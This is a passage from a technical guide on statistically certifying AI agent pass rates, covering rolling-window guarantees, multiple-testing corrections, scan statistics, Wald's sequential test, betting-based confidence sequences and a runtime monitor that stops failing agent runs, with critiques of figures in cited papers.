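| Runs (n) | Window length (k) | Windows (m) | Slack for one window | Slack for all windows | Limit for all windows |
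|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 151 | 0.173 | 0.283 | 29 of 50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 801 | 0.087 | 0.156 | 139 of 200 |

Covering hundreds of windows increases the slack by only 60 to 80%, because the slack depends on the number of windows only through its logarithm. For a slack of 0.05, a single window must contain 600 runs. To keep the same slack, each window must contain 1,981 runs when covering 1,000 windows and 3,363 when covering a million.

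The same formula handles windows of several lengths. To cover all windows of 50 runs and all windows of 100 runs in the same 200, the tester adds the two counts, 151 and 101, and uses m = 252. The slack for the 50-run windows then rises only from 0.283 to 0.292. The tester must fix m in advance, so a monitor that runs with no planned end needs a different method.

### From a PASS verdict to a guarantee for every window

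This slack can be used to repair Bhardwaj's Proposition 3.4, under which a PASS carries over to windows with a loss that shrinks as the test gets longer. The tester first fixes the threshold θ, the certification error α, the window length k, the number of windows m and the window error α_w. After a PASS, the tester claims both that the true pass rate is at least θ and that each of the m windows has a pass rate above θ − √(ln(m/α_w)/(2k)). The probability that the tester makes this joint claim and it is false is at most the larger of α and α_w.

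The proof has two cases. If p is below θ, the claim is false, but the tester makes it only after a PASS, which happens with probability at most α. If p is at least θ, the claim can be false only because some window has a rate of θ − ε or less. That rate is at least ε below p, and the union bound limits the probability of such a window to α_w. The agent has one fixed true pass rate, so only one case applies, and the probability of a false claim is at most the larger of α and α_w.

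With α = α_w = 0.05, the joint claim holds with 95% confidence, so the adjustment of α that Bhardwaj suggests is unnecessary. He in effect adds the two error probabilities, which is valid but looser and gives only 90%.

The argument does not require the verdict and the windows to be independent, so the windows can lie inside the test, after it or across its end. If the refund agent earns a PASS and then handles 200 more requests, the claim is that every 50 consecutive requests will include at least 29 successes. This claim covers only pass rates, not the drift score.

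### When a correction is necessary

The window claim above needs the factor m because one unlucky window is enough to make it false. By the same reasoning, whether a tester who runs several tests has to lower α for each one depends on how many lucky results a false certificate requires.

Suppose a company splits 1,000 runs into 20 separate blocks of 50 and certifies the agent if any block passes a test at α = 0.05. An agent exactly at the threshold gets a certificate with probability up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and an agent slightly below the threshold is almost as likely to get one. With the Clopper–Pearson rule, which requires 47 passes in 50 for θ = 0.85, the probability at the threshold is 61%. Dividing α by 20 limits the total risk of a false certificate to 5%, by the union bound.

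However, this remedy makes the test less likely to certify a good agent. At an allowance of 0.0025, a block passes only if every run in it succeeds, and an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 produces at least one such block in only about 10% of 1,000-run tests. If the agent has not changed between blocks, the company should pool all 1,000 runs into one test, which would certify that agent more than 99% of the time.

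The pilot in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* ran tests at 12 saved states. Taken one at a time, the tests produced one certificate, which disappeared once Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. If 12 independent tests each have up to a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, the chance of at least one is up to 46%, so one certificate among 12 is weak evidence.

If the company instead issues its certificate only when every test passes, each test can use the full α. For example, it could test 20 kinds of refund separately and certify the agent only if all 20 lower limits reach θ. The reason is the same as for the two requirements of Bhardwaj's session definition. This is the intersection–union principle, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Berger. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the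 intuition that the researcher has only one opportunity to make a Type I error.

The actual risk is often far below α. If the agent is exactly at the threshold on two kinds of refund, and the tests are independent, it has to pass both by luck, which has a chance of at most 0.25%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which is about planning experiments with several outcomes, calls the method conservative for this reason. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions a proposal to raise the error level of each individual test to compensate. That would be unsafe for a certificate, because an agent may be perfect on 19 kinds of refund and just below the threshold on the last, and the risk then equals the full error level of that one test.

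Requiring every test to pass makes a good agent more likely to fail. If each test misses a good agent 9% of the time and the tests are independent, the agent passes all 20 only 15% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves the corresponding planning rules. When one success is enough, the planner divides α by the number of tests and leaves the miss probability β unchanged. When every test must succeed, the planner divides only β. For 20 tests with an overall β of 0.10, each test gets β = 0.005. At a margin of 0.05, the Hoeffding planning formula then gives 3,253 runs per test, up from 2,111 at β = 0.10.

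### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

A company may also want a separate certificate for each kind of refund, so it can hand some kinds to the agent and leave others to its staff. The tester then has to limit the probability of issuing even one false certificate, called the family-wise error rate. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, presents three standard ways to control it, with proofs.

The Bonferroni method uses the union bound to give each of the m tests an error allowance of α/m, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. The corollary on joint certification in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* lets each requirement have its own number of runs and error allowance, as long as the tester fixes them beforehand and the allowances add up to no more than the total allowance. The allowances can therefore be unequal, and a tester could give a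 larger one to a kind of refund where the agent's margin is small.

The Šidák method uses a slightly larger allowance for each test, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). If the tests are independent, the chance of no errors is at least 1 − α, but the method can exceed its error limit when tests are negatively related. The gain is also small, because at α = 0.05 the allowance is at most about 2.6% larger than Bonferroni's. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of language models and calculates that the sample has to be 2.11 times as large with Bonferroni and 2.10 times as large with Šidák as it would be with no correction.

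Holm's method keeps Bonferroni's freedom from assumptions and certifies at least as much. It works with p-values. Here, the p-value of a test is the probability that an agent exactly at the threshold would get at least as many passes as the tester observed. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to α, stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 runs on each of three kinds of refund, with θ = 0.85 and α = 0.05:

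| Kind of refund | Passes | p-value | Bonferroni allowance | Holm allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 183 | 0.43% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Damaged goods | 181 | 1.49% | 1.67% | 2.50% |
| Wrong item | 179 | 4.15% | 1.67% | 5.00% |

Bonferroni certifies the agent for late deliveries and damaged goods. Holm certifies it for all three.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false certification at or below α = 5%, even though the last test gets the full 5%. Suppose the agent is truly below the threshold on N of the m kinds. Before the first false certification, the method has certified only kinds on which the agent is good, so it has certified at most m − N kinds. At least N kinds are still waiting, and the current allowance is therefore at most α/N. A false certification then requires one of the N bad kinds to have a p-value of α/N or less, and by the union bound the chance of that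 is at most α.

In practice, Holm often gives only a few more certificates than Bonferroni. In simulations on pass/fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that the power to find the best option was 21.9% with Holm and 21.0% with Bonferroni. Both had a family-wise error of 2.3%. In an example from Hemerik with 279 tests on house prices, the two methods reject the same 36 hypotheses. The choice can still matter in a close case. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied both corrections to the same evaluation data, with the same tolerance and the same 5% family-wise error, and got different selections.

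An advantage of Bonferroni over Holm is that it produces limits as well as decisions. If a tester computes each of the m lower limits at α/m, all of them are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. Holm's decision about one kind of refund depends on the results for the others, so Holm has no equally simple set of limits. Bonferroni is the natural choice for the window guarantee, where the user wants one number that every window will exceed.

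### AgentAssay's suite of scenarios

*AgentAssay* combines many scenarios into a suite, whose verdict is PASS if every scenario passes, FAIL if any scenario fails, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise. Bhardwaj notes that running many scenarios can push the family-wise error above α, so he applies Holm's method. He does not distinguish between the suite's PASS and FAIL verdicts, although they need different treatment.

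A suite PASS needs no correction against false certification, by the intersection–union principle. If the refund agent passed 179 of 200 runs on each of the three kinds of refund, each p-value would be 4.15%, and the tester could soundly certify the whole suite at α = 0.05. With Holm or Bonferroni, the tester would certify nothing, because 4.15% exceeds the α/3 = 1.67% threshold for the smallest p-value.

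A suite FAIL needs a correction for multiple tests, because one unlucky scenario can trigger it. Bhardwaj's cost example has 50 scenarios. With a two-sided 95% interval, an agent exactly at the threshold has about a 2.5% chance of a false FAIL on each one. If the scenarios are independent, this acceptable agent fails about 72% of suite runs. Counting a scenario as failed only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001 reduces that to below 5%. Holm and Bonferroni give the same suite verdict, because both start by comparing the smallest p-value with α/m. Holm helps only in identifying which other scenarios failed.

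The uncorrected PASS rule is sound, but a large suite is hard to pass. The exact test with 420 runs certifies an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 about 91% of the time. If 50 scenarios each get 420 runs, that agent passes all of them less than 1% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing the whole suite, each scenario needs nearly 900 runs, or about 45,000 in total. A developer who sees mostly INCONCLUSIVE suites may have a good agent and too few runs. If one average over all scenarios is enough for the decision, a single test on requests drawn from the whole mixture needs far fewer runs, but it doesn't certify the pass rate on any particular scenario.

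### Why overlapping windows make the union bound loose

The union bound is nearly exact when the bad events rarely happen together, but it is loose for overlapping windows, whose bad events tend to happen together. For example, the windows covering runs 1 to 50 and runs 2 to 51 share 49 runs, so their numbers of passes differ by at most one. A window with very few passes therefore usually has neighbors with very few passes, and the union bound counts each of them separately.

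The effect is large for the refund agent. Under the binomial distribution, which replaces Hoeffding's inequality here, a borderline agent has a 0.0207% chance of fewer than 33 passes in a given window of 50. Multiplying by 151 windows gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the probability that this happens in any window. The true probability is about 0.5%, because such windows come in clumps of six or seven on average.

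The union bound is much tighter for unbroken streaks of failures. *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence* (Fang and Siegmund, 2014) gives a simple formula for the chance of such a streak. For a borderline refund agent, the formula gives a 6.2% chance of five failures in a row somewhere in 1,000 runs, compared with 7.6% from the union bound. A streak of five continues into the next window only if the next run also fails, which happens 15% of the time, so the clumps of overlapping streaks are small.

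Šidák's correction cannot remove the slack that clumping creates, because it treats the windows as if they were independent. For 151 windows, the slack is still 0.283. The correction is safe for overlapping windows because an extra pass can never lower any window's count, and events that extra passes make more likely are positively related.

### Disjoint windows

A tester can avoid the clumps by judging only windows that do not overlap. A sequence of 200 runs contains four such windows of 50. With m = 4, the Hoeffding slack drops from 0.283 to 0.209, and the binomial distribution gives a limit of 36 passes. If the runs are independent, so are the windows, and the tester can multiply their probabilities instead of adding them.

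Disjoint windows can miss a bad stretch that crosses a boundary. Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 20 failures occur in runs 31 to 50 and the other 10 in runs 51 to 70. The windows from 1 to 50 and from 51 to 100 each have 40 passes, so both meet the limit, but runs 26 to 75 contain all 20 failures. Disjoint windows suit a user whose periods have natural boundaries, such as a weekly report, but they do not support a promise about every stretch of 50 consecutive runs.

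### Scan statistics

A tester can calculate the distribution of the worst window directly, which covers every window without counting clumps repeatedly. A scan statistic is the largest number of events in any window of a fixed length. If the events are failures, the window with the most events has the lowest pass rate. The statistician Joseph Naus began the study of scan statistics in the 1960s, and researchers use them to look for suspicious clusters of events, such as disease cases.

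An exact calculation processes the runs one at a time and keeps only the information needed to tell whether a window has gone over its limit. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) illustrates this with the condition that no five consecutive trials contain more than one event. If the events are failures, the calculation only has to track the number of runs since the last failure, because a new failure breaks the condition if it comes within four runs of the previous one. These few states form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next run, and a computer multiplies the probabilities along the sequence.

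For an agent with a true pass rate of 0.98, this method gives a 25% chance that two failures fall within five consecutive runs somewhere in 200 runs. The union bound gives 75%, so a company that used it might think the agent would probably break the rule.

With longer windows and higher limits, the chain has to remember the positions of many recent failures, and the number of states becomes unmanageable. *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) notes that exact formulas exist in only a few situations, so most work uses approximations. For passes and failures, the formula from Fang and Siegmund is short enough to use by hand. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of a failure, and let f be the smallest number of failures that breaks the limit. Then

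P(some window has at least f failures) ≈ 1 − exp(−λ), with λ = (n − k + 1) × P(exactly f failures in one window) × (f/k − q)

The first two factors give the expected number of windows with exactly f failures. The last factor approximates the probability that such a window is the last of its clump, meaning that every later window that overlaps it has fewer failures. Multiplying by this factor counts each clump about once.

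Fang and Siegmund check the formula against accurate published values. One of their cases corresponds to an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 that makes 7,680 runs. The formula gives a 2.96% chance that some window of 30 runs contains at least 12 failures, and the accurate value is 2.94%. The union bound would give 11.7%.

For 151 windows of 50 from a borderline refund agent, a limit of 35 passes corresponds to f = 16. The formula gives λ = 151 × 0.00129 × (0.32 − 0.15), or about 0.033, and hence a probability of 3.3%. For a limit of 36 it gives 7.3%, which is too high for α_w = 0.05. The formula runs slightly low for so short a sequence, but a more laborious approximation by Naus gives 3.5% and 8.1%, and the limit stays at 35. The methods compare as follows for a true pass rate of 0.85 and α_w = 0.05:

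| Windows judged in 200 runs | Method | Lowest acceptable count in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | Hoeffding | 34 |
| One, chosen in advance | Binomial | 38 |
| 4 disjoint windows | Hoeffding with union bound | 33 |
| 4 disjoint windows | Binomial with union bound | 36 |
| All 151 windows | Hoeffding with union bound | 29 |
| All 151 windows | Binomial with union bound | 33 |
| All 151 windows | Scan statistic | 35 |

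Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the binomial distribution raises the limit for all windows by four passes, and replacing the union bound with the scan statistic raises it by two more. A tester with limited time should start with the binomial distribution, since any statistics package can calculate its probabilities. With the scan statistic, the limit for all 151 windows is only one pass lower than the limit for four disjoint windows.

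The difference also affects how good an agent has to be. Suppose a user requires at least 43 passes (86%) in every window of 50 over 200 runs. An agent with a true pass rate of about 0.92 has a 95% chance of meeting this requirement in a single window. To have the same chance across all 151 windows, it needs a rate of about 0.95 under the scan statistic, or about 0.965 under the binomial with the union bound. With the looser method, the developer has to reduce the failure rate from 5% to 3.5% only because the union bound ignores the overlap between windows.

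The scan statistic assumes that every run in the sequence has the same pass rate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound also holds when requests differ in difficulty, as long as the average true pass rate in each window is at least θ. For long windows, the scan statistic is also an approximation without a usable error bound, because the constants in Fang and Siegmund's theorem are too large to be useful. A tester who has to defend a guarantee to a regulator may prefer a threshold of 33 passes from the binomial and the union bound, or even 29 if the requests vary, to 35 from an approximation. The scan statistic is the better choice for an internal alarm, where a false signal takes an hour of someone's time.

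## Stopping early and monitoring continuously

The certificates and window guarantees so far require the number of runs or windows to be fixed before the test begins, but teams often don't work this way. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships its agent when the number looks good enough. A fixed-n certificate does not cover this practice, because each look gives a below-threshold agent another chance to pass by luck, and the team stops the first time it does.

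Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how quickly the error grows. They considered a two-sided 5% test that someone repeats after every equal-sized batch of normally distributed data, always using all the data so far:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
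| 1,000 | 53% |

About half of these false results would favor the agent. A one-sided certificate designed for a 2.5% error rate would therefore have a rate of nearly 10% after ten looks. With unlimited looks, the chance of a false result approaches 100%. Errors accumulate much more slowly under Hoeffding's rule, since a borderline refund agent passes a single look at 200 runs only 0.007% of the time. But the inequality gives no guarantee for repeated looks.

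### Spending the error over time

The union bound can repair this even if nobody knows how many looks there will be. The tester divides α into an infinite series of shrinking allowances whose sum is α. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one suitable choice for look t is

α_t = 6α/(π²t²)

With α = 0.05, this allows a 3.04% risk of a false certificate at the first look, 0.76% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. The total risk is at most the sum of these allowances, which never exceeds 5% however long the test continues.

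Suppose the tester of the refund agent looks at the results after every 200 runs. At the first look, the Clopper–Pearson rule with an allowance of 3.04% requires 180 passes, because a borderline agent gets at least that many 2.55% of the time. The refund agent has 180, so the tester can certify it immediately. A fixed test would have required 179, so the option to continue after the first look raises the requirement by one pass here. At the second look, the rule would require 358 passes in 400.

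With Hoeffding's inequality, the test needs more runs. The slack at look t, after n runs, is √(ln(π²t²/(6α))/(2n)). If the observed rate stays at 0.90, the lower bound first reaches 0.85 at the eighth look, after 1,600 runs, when the slack falls to 0.05 or less. A fixed test needs 600 runs. Looking less often as the test goes on keeps the slack smaller. If the tester doubles the total number of runs from each look to the next, the eleventh look comes after 204,800 runs, and the slack is only 1.7 times that of a fixed test of the same size.

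### A rolling window that never ends

The same series can cover an endless sequence of windows. If window j gets an error allowance of 6α_w/(π²j²), its slack is

ε_j = √(ln(π²j²/(6α_w))/(2k))

The slack here depends on the window's position, rather than on the total number of windows as it did for a fixed set. It keeps growing with each window because k stays the same. With k = 50, α_w = 0.05 and a true pass rate of 0.85, the guaranteed minimum is 34 passes in the first window, 25 in the 151st and 20 in the 10,000th.

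No method can keep the limit fixed forever with windows of fixed length, because even an unchanged agent that passes 85% of its independent runs will eventually fail 50 in a row, though the wait would be extremely long. To keep the slack constant, the tester has to lengthen the windows. A slack of 0.10 requires 1,096 runs in the 10,000th window and 1,557 in the millionth.

A company that needs short windows can instead reset its error allowance every 1,000 windows. An agent whose pass rate stays at the threshold would then cause a false alarm in at most one of every 20 such periods on average. This guarantee is usually more useful for an alarm, but it no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole lifetime.

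### Wald's sequential test

The union bound keeps the error guarantee valid across repeated checks, but it isn't designed to minimize the number of runs. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, evaluates the results after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for a decision.

The tester starts with two specific hypotheses about the true pass rate. For the refund agent, these could be 0.85, the threshold, and 0.90, which is good enough to certify. After each run, the tester updates the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results than the first. A pass adds ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057, and a failure adds ln(0.10/0.15), or −0.405, so one failure cancels about seven passes.

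Two boundaries determine when to stop. With a certification error α and a miss probability β, Wald's boundaries are

certify when the ratio reaches ln((1 − β)/α); stop without a certificate when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α))

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25, and the tester keeps running the agent while the log-likelihood ratio stays between them. The refund agent's 180 passes and 20 failures give a ratio of 2.18. If the ratio crossed neither boundary along the way, 13 more passes in a row would earn the certificate.

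The upper boundary limits how often a borderline agent is certified because every sequence of results that reaches it is at least (1 − β)/α = 18 times as likely for the good agent as for the borderline one. The good agent's total chance of a certificate is therefore at least 18 times the borderline agent's. The good agent's chance can't exceed 1, so the borderline agent's is at most 1/18, or 5.6%. This is slightly above α because Wald's boundaries are approximate. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit can use ln(1/α) = 3.00 as the upper boundary, but the refund agent would then need 15 more passes.

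The expected number of runs is the average final value of the log-likelihood ratio divided by its average change per run. For an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90, the log-likelihood ratio rises by 0.0109 per run on average, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Chernoff bound. The test ends at 2.89 about 90% of the time and at −2.25 about 10% of the time, so the average final value is 2.38 and the expected length is about 218 runs. The same calculation gives about 163 runs for an agent at 0.85. These figures are slightly low because the last step usually overshoots the boundary.

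The fixed exact test with similar error rates needed 420 runs, so the sequential test saves about half. If the true rate is about 0.876, between the two hypothesized rates, the ratio has no average drift and the expected length rises to about 280 runs. Individual tests can run past 420, so the company needs to budget for a long test even though most tests will be short. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates has a lower expected length at either hypothesized rate, but their theorem doesn't cover the rates in between.

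### The sequential test in AgentAssay

Bhardwaj uses Wald's test to check that an agent has not become worse. In his example, an acceptable agent passes 90% of its runs and a degraded one passes 80%, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. His likelihood ratio has the degraded agent in the numerator, so failures raise it and the verdict is PASS when it reaches the lower boundary. Here α limits the chance of flagging an acceptable agent and β limits the chance of passing a degraded one, which is the reverse of their roles in a certificate.

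He reports expected lengths of 52 runs for the acceptable agent and 34 for the degraded one, but his formulas give about 54 for both. Each length is the average final ratio divided by the average step, which is −1.99/−0.0367 for the acceptable agent and 2.38/0.0444 for the degraded one. His formula for the acceptable agent also has a sign error, in both the main text and the appendix, that would make the expected length negative.

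The mistake exaggerates the savings for degraded agents. He reports savings of 52% and 69% compared with a fixed test of 109 runs. With 54 runs in both cases, the saving is about 50% in each. The comparison with 109 is reasonable because a fixed test of a single agent with these error rates needs about 100 runs, but 109 does not follow from his sample-size formula.

He reports a larger saving in his experiment. Across ten combinations of model and task, each repeated 25 times, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. But every agent passed every run, so the test always reached PASS in the fewest possible runs. This explains why the number of runs had a standard deviation of zero and why the saving was almost the same for online shopping, customer support and programming.

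A fixed test could also have used only 22 runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 passes 22 runs in a row 9.8% of the time, so a test that allows no failures would rule out that rate at an error of 10%. The experiment shows that a perfect agent needed fewer than 100 runs. It included no agent with a lower pass rate, so it does not show how often the sequential test passes a bad agent.

Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario in routine software releases, which he considers adequate for detecting a drop in pass rate of at least 0.15. For a drop from 0.90 to 0.75, Wald's formulas give average test lengths of about 28 runs for the acceptable agent and 26 for the degraded one. These averages are so close to the limit that many tests would reach it without a decision. The tester must report those tests as INCONCLUSIVE, because choosing whichever hypothesis is ahead at run 30 would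 add errors that Wald's boundaries do not cover.

He also suggests a "warm start", in which results from an earlier version of the agent set the starting value of the ratio. He says this adds little error if there are no more than 20 earlier runs. In his example, however, 20 earlier passes would put the ratio at −2.36, past the PASS boundary of −2.25, so the new version would pass without being run. Earlier results can help a tester choose the two hypotheses, but the ratio should start at zero when certifying a new version.

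### Are 58 and 184 comparable?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* compares Wald's sequential test with Hoeffding's inequality in two cases. For a threshold of 0.85 and an alternative of 0.95, Bhardwaj and colleagues say Wald's test needs about 58 sessions and Hoeffding's inequality needs 184. For a precision of 0.01, they give about 300 and 18,445. In both cases, the two methods are used to answer different questions.

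Estimating any pass rate to within ±0.10 takes 184 sessions. Deciding whether a rate is 0.85 or 0.95 takes 58 sessions on average when the true rate is 0.95. The formula behind the 58, ln(1/α)/KL(0.95‖0.85), gives 59, and the same formula applies to a fixed test with the Chernoff bound when the observed rate is 0.95. Much of the difference between 58 and 184 therefore comes from the choice of bound and the narrower question.

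For a fair comparison, both tests should have the same error rates. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, an exact fixed-size test can separate a pass rate of 0.85 from one of 0.95 with 76 runs, of which at least 70 must pass. Wald's test takes about 47 runs on average if the agent's true rate is 0.95 and about 28 if it is 0.85. The saving is worthwhile but much smaller than in the paper's comparison.

The second pair, 18,445 and 300 sessions, is further apart. The 18,445 sessions are enough at any pass rate. The 300 is close to the 299 straight passes that certify a threshold of 0.99, and to the roughly 298 runs that the sequential formula gives for an agent that never fails. Stopping early saves no runs here, because a fixed test that allows no failures is just as short. The formula gives about 1,940 runs for an agent with a true pass rate of 0.995, and about 7,500 for separating 0.86 from 0.85,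 where the precision is also 0.01. So 300 sessions are enough for a precision of 0.01 only if the threshold is near 0.99 and the agent is almost perfect.

### Betting on passes

Wald's test requires the tester to choose both boundaries beforehand. A more flexible approach treats the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every run that the agent will pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses the rule

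new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(r − θ))

where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ controls the size of the bet. The bettor may change λ between runs but must choose it before seeing the next result. It can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1/θ, so the stake never reaches zero.

If the agent passes with probability exactly θ, the bet is fair and the expected stake stays the same. If the agent is below the threshold, the bettor loses on average. The stake can then become large only by luck, and Ville's inequality limits how often that happens:

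P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching a stake of 20. No stopping rule can turn fair or losing bets into an average profit, so the expected final stake is at most 1. If the bettor reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be above 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. This is Markov's inequality applied to the stake at the moment of stopping. The tester can check the stake after every run, stop at any time, and certify the agent if the stake has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of certifying it wrongly.

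The size of the bet affects how soon a good agent gets a certificate, but not the error guarantee. For an agent expected to pass at a rate p₁, the best fixed bet is λ = (p₁ − θ)/(θ(1 − θ)). With θ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.90, this is 0.392, so a pass multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.85 and a failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.15. The stake is then the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. After 180 passes and 20 failures it would be 8.8, which favors the agent but is too low for a certificate at α = 0.05. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this equality, and found no difference between the two calculations when they checked their software on five pairs of rates and three sequences of results.

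If nobody can guess p₁, the bettor can divide the initial stake among several values of λ. With ten equal shares, the total is always at least a tenth of what the bettor would have had by betting the whole stake at the best of the ten values. For the refund agent, splitting the stake adds at most about 210 runs on average.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1 − α all of the intervals contain the true pass rate. The intervals from the shrinking allowances above form one if the tester uses two-sided limits. Betting gives another, which the statistician Herbert Robbins developed for pass/fail data. After s passes in n runs, it keeps every candidate rate q for which

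P(exactly s passes in n runs if the rate is q) > α/(n + 1)

This is equivalent to dividing the initial stake evenly among all alternative rates from 0 to 1. A rate leaves the interval when the bets against it have multiplied the stake by 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true rate ever leaves is at most α.

For the refund agent's 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end of this interval is about 0.812. The two-sided Hoeffding limit is lower, at 0.804, even though it is valid only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Using the binomial probabilities tightens the interval by more than allowing repeated looks widens it. If the observed rate stayed at 0.90, the lower end would reach 0.85 after about 600 runs, the same number that a one-sided Hoeffding test with a fixed number of runs needs.

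### The certificate in Agent Behavioral Contracts II

To test their betting certificate, Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 runs by an agent whose pass rate was exactly the 0.80 threshold. They used α = 0.05 and six values of λ, from 0.125 to 1.2375. For each λ, at most 4.71% of sequences ever earned a certificate. Ville's inequality guarantees at most 5%, so the simulation mainly checks that the software implements the rule correctly.

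The paper also gives the average time to a certificate, from 14.6 runs for the largest λ to 403.9 for the smallest, and concludes that a badly chosen bet can make detection 28 times slower. But these times come from the borderline agent, so they measure how quickly it gets a false certificate, not how many runs a good agent needs to get a correct one.

The ranking is very different for a good agent, such as one with a true pass rate of 0.90. With λ = 1.2375, one failure reduces the stake by 99%, and an early certificate requires 14 straight passes. This agent achieves that only 23% of the time, and after a failure it will probably never be certified. With λ = 0.625, the best choice for this agent, a certificate takes about 82 runs on average. With the smallest λ, it takes about 256.

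Once the tester issues a certificate, it remains in force. In one check, the software certified an agent at run 14 and kept the certificate through 340 consecutive failures. The error guarantee still holds, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α, and later failures don't change that bound. But 340 failures in a row mean that the agent has changed, so a company needs a separate alarm for the current pass rate.

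That alarm can bet on failures instead of passes, but it must restart regularly. Suppose its bets compare pass rates of 0.71 and 0.85, and the ticket agent falls from 93% to 71% after 800 tickets. The stake shrinks to almost nothing during the good period, and after the drop it would need nearly 1,600 more tickets to reach 20. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, method avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. If the company sounds the alarm when the stake reaches 10,000, an unchanged agent at 0.85 produces a false alarm no more than once in 10,000 tickets on average, and the alarm detects the drop to 0.71 after about 145 tickets. Bhardwaj mentions CUSUM as a basis for continuous testing in production but leaves the details to future work.

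### Bounds for a whole monitoring period

Betting can also help decide whether to interrupt an agent while it is working. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) monitors the steps of a single run. At each step, a set of simple rules determines whether to give a warning, based on signs such as repeated actions and tool errors. The monitor bets that warnings are more frequent than is normal in a successful run, and it stops the agent when the stake reaches 1/α.

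Their monitoring period has a first and a last step at which the monitor may intervene. One of their results bounds the difference between the observed share of warnings and its expected value at every step in that period simultaneously. For a period from step T₀ to step T₁ and an error allowance of 0.05, the bound at step t is the smaller of two slacks:

- √(ln(40M)/(2t)), where M is the number of steps in the period
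- ½(1 + T₀/t) × √(ln(40)/(2T₀))

The slack that contains M comes from a union bound over the steps. The other slack does not depend on the length of the period. It comes from applying Ville's inequality to the exponential in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, with s fixed in advance, which covers all the steps at once. For a period from step 50 to step 500, the combined bound starts at 0.192, where the union bound alone would give 0.313, and falls to 0.099 at the end.

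The same mathematics applies if each step is a complete test run. A tester who wants the option to stop the refund test anywhere between 200 and 1,000 runs needs a slack of 0.096 at 200 runs and 0.058 at 1,000, compared with 0.087 and 0.039 for fixed tests of those sizes. The bound covers averages of all runs from the first onward, so it does not limit how bad a rolling window of the latest 50 runs can be.

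A second result limits false interventions. If the expected share of warnings stays below a reference level throughout the period in all but a fraction ε₀ of successful runs, the monitor interrupts a successful run with probability at most ε₀ + α. Because the rules and the reference level come from past runs, Chen and colleagues also prove a version for learned monitors. This version requires that new runs resemble the training runs and that the learned monitor's behavior stay nearly the same when some training runs change.

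The method was tested with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The rules were learned from 180 runs and evaluated on another 120, with α = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.10 and a monitoring period from step 50 to step 500. With the bet used in this test, the stake cannot reach 100 before step 73, even with a warning at every step.

The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and saved 34.46% of the tokens. It also stopped 3 of the 22 runs that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. This is above the 11% bound given by α + ε₀, but 22 runs are too few to show that the bound was violated, since the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3% to 35%. The success rate was 21.59% among the runs the monitor allowed to finish, compared with 18.33% among all runs, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. The monitor is therefore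 useful where failed runs are expensive and the company can accept losing some successful ones.

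## When runs are not independent draws from one fixed agent

Most of the certificates so far assume that a tester draws tasks at random, runs one unchanged agent on them independently, and scores every run correctly. The refund test met these conditions, with 200 random requests and one run on each, but many tests of agents do not.

### Ten runs on each of 20 tasks

Suppose the tester draws only 20 refund requests and runs the agent ten times on each. These 200 runs give much less information about how the agent will handle new requests than 200 independent runs would. In the extreme case, the agent passes some requests every time and fails the others every time, so the repeats add no information. A borderline agent, with a true pass rate of 0.85, then passes 18 or more of the 20 requests in 40% of tests. Those tests have at least 180 passes each, so the Clopper–Pearson rule, which requires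 179, certifies the agent in 40% of tests, even though its error rate was supposed to be below 5%.

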